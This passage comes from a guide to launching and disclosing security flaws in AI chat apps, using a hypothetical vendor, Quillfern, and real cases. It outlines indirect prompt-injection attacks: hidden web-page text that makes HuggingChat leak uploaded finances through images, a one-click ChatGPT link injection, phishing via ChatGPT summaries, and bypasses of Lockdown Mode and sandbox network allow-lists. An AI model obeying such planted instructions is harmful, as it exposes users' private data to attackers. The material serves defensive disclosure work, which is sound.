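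Leaving a feature off by default protects everyone who doesn't need it. Other people can choose to turn it on, although the setting's label may mislead them. Claude's sandbox came with network access switched on, in a mode labelled "Package managers only". Rehberger pointed out that users might assume this mode was secure. Quillfern could launch uploads for everyone and leave only the sandbox's network access off by default, since most people who upload a document just want to ask about it.

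Of the five, reduced network access does the most against data theft, because it doesn't depend on how many people use the feature or whether anyone is watching. It can also mean fewer interruptions for users. InfoQ reports that permission requests fell by 84% when Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocks the network by default. However, attackers can exploit the exceptions. The Files API attack needed only one permitted address, and Rehberger thought it quite possible that others on the same list would allow something similar. Pluto Security found three layers of network protection in Cowork and a web search feature that bypasses all of them. Vendors can also limit the private data an app can reach. For example, Anthropic lets administrators restrict which folders users may attach in some versions of Claude's desktop app.

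An off switch shortens an attack once someone notices it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* counted 174 settings that let Anthropic change what Cowork can do without waiting for users to update the app. A vendor with that control can react in minutes, but it can't recover files that an attacker has already copied, and thefts like these leave few signs. The vendor should also consider how much to switch off. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a flaw in Dispatch, a feature that let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude on their computer. A malicious browser extension could use the flaw to run code on that computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design, so removing Dispatch alone doesn't solve the problem.

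Quillfern invites ten researchers for two weeks, including everyone whose report it reopened. It then turns on uploads for 1,000 users, with the sandbox's connection off and a switch that staff have already tested on all three apps. It will open the feature to everyone after a month if the emailed images are gone, the direct tests pass in every app and no report is rated High. The connection to the package supplier stays off until Quillfern can limit it to the company's own account, and turning it on will count as a new launch with its own check.

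## Agreeing on dates and publishing

The person who reported Quillfern's image leak wanted to publish an account after the fix and offered to agree on a date. An agreed date gives Quillfern time to fix the leak before attackers can read about it, and the reporter knows the wait will end even if Quillfern never fixes it. Many reporters ask for 90 days, largely because of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

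### How Project Zero sets its deadlines

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule called 90+30. A vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people could install the update. If it missed the deadline, Project Zero normally published on day 90. A vendor could get 14 more days if it promised a fix within that time, but Project Zero still published the details by day 120. If a vendor refused to fix a flaw, Project Zero published it, so a "won't fix" reply like the one OpenAI gave about ChatGPT's image leak would have ended the waiting period.

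Project Zero's researchers used to let vendors choose the date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google Project Zero (2019), an FAQ last updated in July 2025, counts 1,927 flaws since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (about 85%) within 90 days and 238 more within a 14-day extension, bringing the total to 96.9%. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so other reporters may not do as well.

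In July 2025 the team began a trial of early notices. It publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Willis, who announced the trial, was mainly concerned about components. A chip maker may have a fix ready before phone makers include it in their own updates, and phone makers who see an early notice know to ask for it.

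Silvanovich (2026) announced a stricter rule in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November. Project Zero now publishes the details 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. The wait falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich's main reason is that language models help attackers find flaws sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days of secrecy no longer protect anyone. Project Zero also reports far more flaws than it used to and can't keep negotiating over each one. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the early notices and sets a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

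Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users while vendors were still speeding up their work. They also feared that engineers would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones, or that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying. Because of these objections, Project Zero is shortening the wait in stages.

The 30-day limit will be hard to meet. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, updated on 3 November 2026, lists 57 reports from this year that vendors had resolved. Only 19 of these took 30 days or less, and 36 took 60 days or less. The true pace is probably slower, because the count leaves out reports that are still open, including six that were already overdue.

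### Whether the rule suits hosted apps

All the reports on that list concern software that people or device makers install, such as image decoders, drivers and operating systems. The old rule's 30 extra days gave people time to update. A vendor that runs a chat app on its own servers can protect every web user at once, so it doesn't need the extra days.

Two ChatGPT cases show how much the wait between a fix and publication can vary. OpenAI fixed the account takeover through shared ChatGPT links on 26 October 2026, and Goyal (2026) described it in *Do the Math* two days later. OpenAI fixed the leak through a hidden route out of ChatGPT's code environment on 20 February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Check Point Research published its account 38 days later, on 30 March. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak.

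If a flaw exists only on a website, waiting a few days to publish is enough once the reporter has confirmed the fix. Attackers can take apart an update on their own phone, but not a change on a vendor's server, although they may notice its effects, such as an image that no longer loads. A longer wait mainly delays telling users that their data was at risk.

In this respect, Project Zero's new rule is worse than the old one for vendors that fix flaws quickly. A flaw fixed on day 10 used to become public on day 40, but now becomes public on day 90 unless the vendor asks for an earlier date, which vendors of hosted apps should do.

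Dates are harder to set for flaws in phone apps and model behaviour. People may keep using an old version of a phone app for months, which leaves them exposed unless the vendor can fix the flaw on its servers, as Quillfern could by removing outside image addresses from replies. A fix that depends on training the model has no clear finishing date, because training may make the attack less likely to work without making it impossible.

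Silvanovich says Project Zero often needs several exchanges with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw is fixed, particularly when the code runs somewhere outsiders can't see it. Project Zero still tracks fixes under the new rule, but the publication date no longer depends on them. That suits AI apps, since a reporter and a vendor could argue for weeks about whether a flaw is fixed if the attack still works 2% of the time.

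A sensible agreement for a hosted app would therefore allow publication a week after the reporter confirms the fix or on day 90, whichever comes first. Ninety days is much longer than the two weeks Anthropic took to close an image route, but Microsoft took ten weeks to close one in Bing Chat, so a 60-day limit would have expired before its fix.

### A cooperative case that took 87 days

In 2025 Tenable reported that a link to ChatGPT could include a question, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the page opened. An attacker could use the question to make ChatGPT summarise a hostile website, so a single click was enough to start an indirect prompt injection. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) includes this timeline:

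| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 0 | Tenable reported the flaw. |
| 21 April | 6 | Tenable tried again. |
| 22 April | 7 | OpenAI released a fix to 1% of users. |
| 30 April | 15 | OpenAI told Tenable that everyone now had the fix. |
| 6 May | 21 | Tenable found that the flaw was still there and sent more information. |
| 8 May | 23 | OpenAI asked for ideas, and Tenable suggested more ways to fix the flaw. |
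| 7 June | 53 | OpenAI was still working on a fix. Tenable had asked for news twice. |
| 29 June | 75 | Tenable gave two weeks' notice of publication. |
| 11 July | 87 | OpenAI reported a new fix. |
| 14 July | 90 | Tenable's planned publication date. |

The July fix improved the check that ChatGPT runs on web addresses. It also limited automatic submission, using information from the browser about whether the user had followed a link from another site.

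A vendor should not date a fix from the day it reaches the first 1% of users, because the other 99% remain exposed. Releasing to 1% first is still a reasonable way to find out whether the change breaks anything. The 30 April date was no more reliable. A reporter who trusted OpenAI's message and published 30 days later would have published on 30 May, while OpenAI was still looking for a solution. Tenable avoided this by testing again. Its timeline ends with OpenAI's message of 11 July and includes no test of the second fix.

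After weeks with little news, OpenAI announced the second fix twelve days after Tenable gave notice. The deadline may have sped up the work, or the timing may be a coincidence. Either way, Tenable had told OpenAI what would happen and when, so the publication date came as no surprise.

### When the vendor is silent or rejects the report

PromptArmor got no answer from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and runs a chat app called HuggingChat. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates the image leak with a web page of customer reviews. Hidden text on the page makes HuggingChat leak quarterly finances from a file the user uploaded to the same chat.

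PromptArmor reported the HuggingChat leak to Hugging Face on 1 December 2025. After hearing nothing from the company's security team, it published so that users could take precautions. That decision is easy to defend because HuggingChat's users could not have known that their app was vulnerable, while attackers already knew the method, since other vendors had been fixing the same leak since 2023. PromptArmor also left out the hidden text and explained how to fix the leak.

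A reporter who gets no reply should try a second contact before publishing, since the first message may have gone to an abandoned mailbox. Tenable, for example, wrote again after six days. If the second contact also fails, the reporter can go to CERT/CC, or give the vendor a publication date and keep to it.

OpenAI gave Permiso conflicting answers. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes a phishing attack on ChatGPT's page summaries, which could also show fake security alerts and QR codes. Permiso reported this on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bug bounty. The next day, OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which OpenAI marked "Not Applicable" and then changed to a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published on 29 May. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can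 Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) retold the story three days later. OpenAI's reasons for its decisions are not public.

The first rejection may have been fair, and Permiso rightly responded by adding steps and screenshots. Its first title also overstated the published findings. The title mentioned data exfiltration, but the images gave the attacker only the user's internet address, browser details and the time of the visit, not the conversation.

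The other two labels have opposite implications for publication. "Not Applicable" means that OpenAI saw nothing to fix, so Permiso had no reason to delay publishing. A duplicate may be a serious flaw that engineers are already fixing. Permiso couldn't tell whether waiting a few more weeks would protect anyone. A vendor that closes a report as a duplicate should give the date of the first report and the date when publication becomes acceptable. Later reporters can then keep to the same publication date, and a new duplicate doesn't restart the wait.

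### What to publish, and when

Permiso published the hidden instructions in full, although its timeline lists no fix. A description and a screenshot would have warned users just as well without giving attackers text to copy, though the instructions were plain requests that anyone could have written in a few minutes.

Project Zero publishes working demonstrations. It argues, reasonably, that a typical report covers only one part of an attack, so criminals would need a lot of skill and time to complete it, while defenders can use the demonstration to test whether a fix works. But it also notes that attackers prefer published design flaws and logic errors that take little extra work. A prompt injection is usually that sort of flaw, since an attacker may only need to copy the hidden text into an email and change the address that receives the data.

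For AI apps, it therefore makes sense to publish in stages.

| Situation | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The vendor is working on a fix, and the flaw is secret. | Nothing yet. |
| The flaw is already public, or the deadline has passed without a fix. | The design flaw, the apps and data at risk, and any setting that protects users. Leave out the hostile text. |
| The reporter has confirmed the fix in every app. | A full account, including success rates, dates and how the fix works. |
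| Other vendors with the same flaw have fixed it too. | The hostile text, if it would help people test their own products. |

Most readers need only a description of the design flaw, such as "The app loads images from any address the model writes." Users can learn from it what can happen, and other vendors can learn what to check. Attackers can also learn where to look, so the reporter should normally wait for the fix before publishing even this description.

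Before giving advice about a protective setting, a reporter should repeat the attack with the setting on. They should then publish the result and the versions of the app they tested. Check Point got around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which would have seemed a safe recommendation until then.

Users might also benefit from a warning before the fix, but the warning can help attackers. Quillfern estimated losses of $30,000 a month after uploads launch, assuming a 10% chance that an attacker knew about the leak. Suppose a public warning tells users to turn off images, and the chance rises to 15% because attackers can guess the leak from the advice. The expected loss would be $45,000 a month if nobody followed the advice, so a third of users would have to follow it to bring the loss back to $30,000. Few consumer warnings persuade that many people, so it would be better for Quillfern to turn images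 off for everyone.

If the flaw is already public, the calculation changes. The warning then gives attackers nothing new, and every user who follows it is safer.

Project Zero's early notices reveal much less than a warning about images would. Willis admits that they could bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, but accepts this to keep the policy consistent. Most consumer chat apps are products of this kind, so an early notice about one would alert no other company that has to pass on a fix. It would also encourage strangers to test an app they can attack by typing into it. An early notice may still be useful if several vendors build on the same faulty component.

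### When a launch falls inside the waiting period

Suppose the reporter sent the Quillfern report on 5 November 2026. Day 90 is 3 February 2027, but Quillfern plans to turn on file uploads on 20 January, which would make the leak much more serious. Under a simple 90-day agreement, users would be exposed to the more serious leak for two weeks, and the one outsider who knew about it would have promised not to disclose it.

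PromptArmor faced this problem with Slack AI. It reported a flaw on the day Slack AI launched a file feature, and published six days later. With Claude Cowork, it published two days after the product launched, when Rehberger had already made the underlying flaw public.

The fairest rule is that the fix is due on the launch date or day 90, whichever comes first. If the vendor launches with the flaw open, the reporter may publish the design flaw that day. Quillfern could raise the serious objection that this tells attackers about the leak just when it becomes useful to them. On the earlier estimates, two weeks with the leak open would cost about $14,000 on average if it were kept secret, and about $140,000 if attackers certainly knew about it.

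The rule therefore works only if it changes the vendor's plans, so both sides need to agree on it before anyone sets a launch date. Quillfern would then know that it can avoid the larger loss by delaying uploads or fixing the leak. If it launches anyway but can finish the fix within days, the reporter would do better to wait than to insist on publishing.

A vendor may not want to tell an outsider about an unreleased product. It can give notice that one of the inputs in the report is coming without naming the product or the day. Quillfern's agreement might read:

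> **Publication of the image leak report.** You sent us this report on 5 November 2026. You may publish a full account seven days after you confirm that the fix works in all our apps. You may publish on 3 February 2027, 90 days after your report, even if the leak is still open, but in that case we ask you to leave out any text that others could copy to carry out the attack. If we plan to release one of the inputs you named, even as a pilot, before 3 February, we will tell you at least 14 days ahead and ask you to test the fix. If we release it with the leak open, you may publish the design flaw and advice for users on the same day. If we decide not to fix the leak, you may publish as soon as we tell you. If your report is a duplicate, we will give you the date of the first report and count the 90 days from then. If the leak becomes public or we learn that someone is using it, we will tell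 you within one working day, and either of us may warn users at once.

### CVE identifiers for hosted apps

Once the details are public, people need a way to refer to the flaw. Permiso called its attack ChatGPhish, and other researchers have invented names of their own. A CVE identifier gives everyone the same reference, but flaws in hosted apps often don't get one.

The system works best for software that people install. An article in The Hacker News lists CVE-2026-25592 and CVE-2026-26030, two flaws in Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft toolkit that programmers build into their own AI products. A programmer can look up the CVE numbers, find out which versions are vulnerable and install a newer one. The article gives no CVE number for Permiso's ChatGPT attack, or for a similar attack that Permiso demonstrated on Microsoft Copilot's email summaries in March 2026.

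A flaw in a hosted service can still get a CVE identifier. Since 2024, Microsoft has issued them for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers have nothing to install. For example, it fixed the leak that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 on its own servers, but the leak still received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The vendor usually decides whether to issue an identifier, because many large vendors assign them for their own products. If the vendor declines, the reporter can ask CERT/CC for one.

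Users may want to know about a flaw the vendor has already fixed, even though a CVE entry for it gives them nothing to fix themselves. Microsoft closed the three ReLeak routes over about two months. A company that used Copilot during that time would need to know which routes were open on which dates to decide what to look for in its records. Without a CVE number, a public notice is harder to find, and security tools that track those numbers are likely to miss the flaw. Researchers who count vulnerabilities will also underestimate how often hosted apps leak.

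Most consumers never look at the CVE catalogue, so an identifier alone would help them little. Quillfern should also keep a public page that lists each fixed flaw, the data at risk, the dates of exposure and the apps involved.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required some vendors to notify the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has affected it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, explains that the vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The Act requires a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website.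 The rules also cover products that were on sale before 11 September.

Whether the Act covers a chat app depends on how the vendor supplies it. The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software, and it counts the vendor's own remote processing as part of a product if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. Quillfern's phone and desktop apps would probably be covered, along with the servers that produce their replies, but a chatbot available only through a website probably would not. The same leak could therefore trigger the reporting duty in one version of an app but not another, and a vendor with both would be wise to report the leak whichever version it affects.

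The Act does not set a publication date for researchers, and a researcher's private demonstration does not count as exploitation by an attacker. Most of the leaks in ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot became known through such demonstrations, with no known victims, so they would not have required a report. The vendor must also tell affected users once it knows about an attack. Quillfern will therefore have to keep enough records of outgoing requests to notice a theft, and have someone available at weekends to file the first warning within a day.
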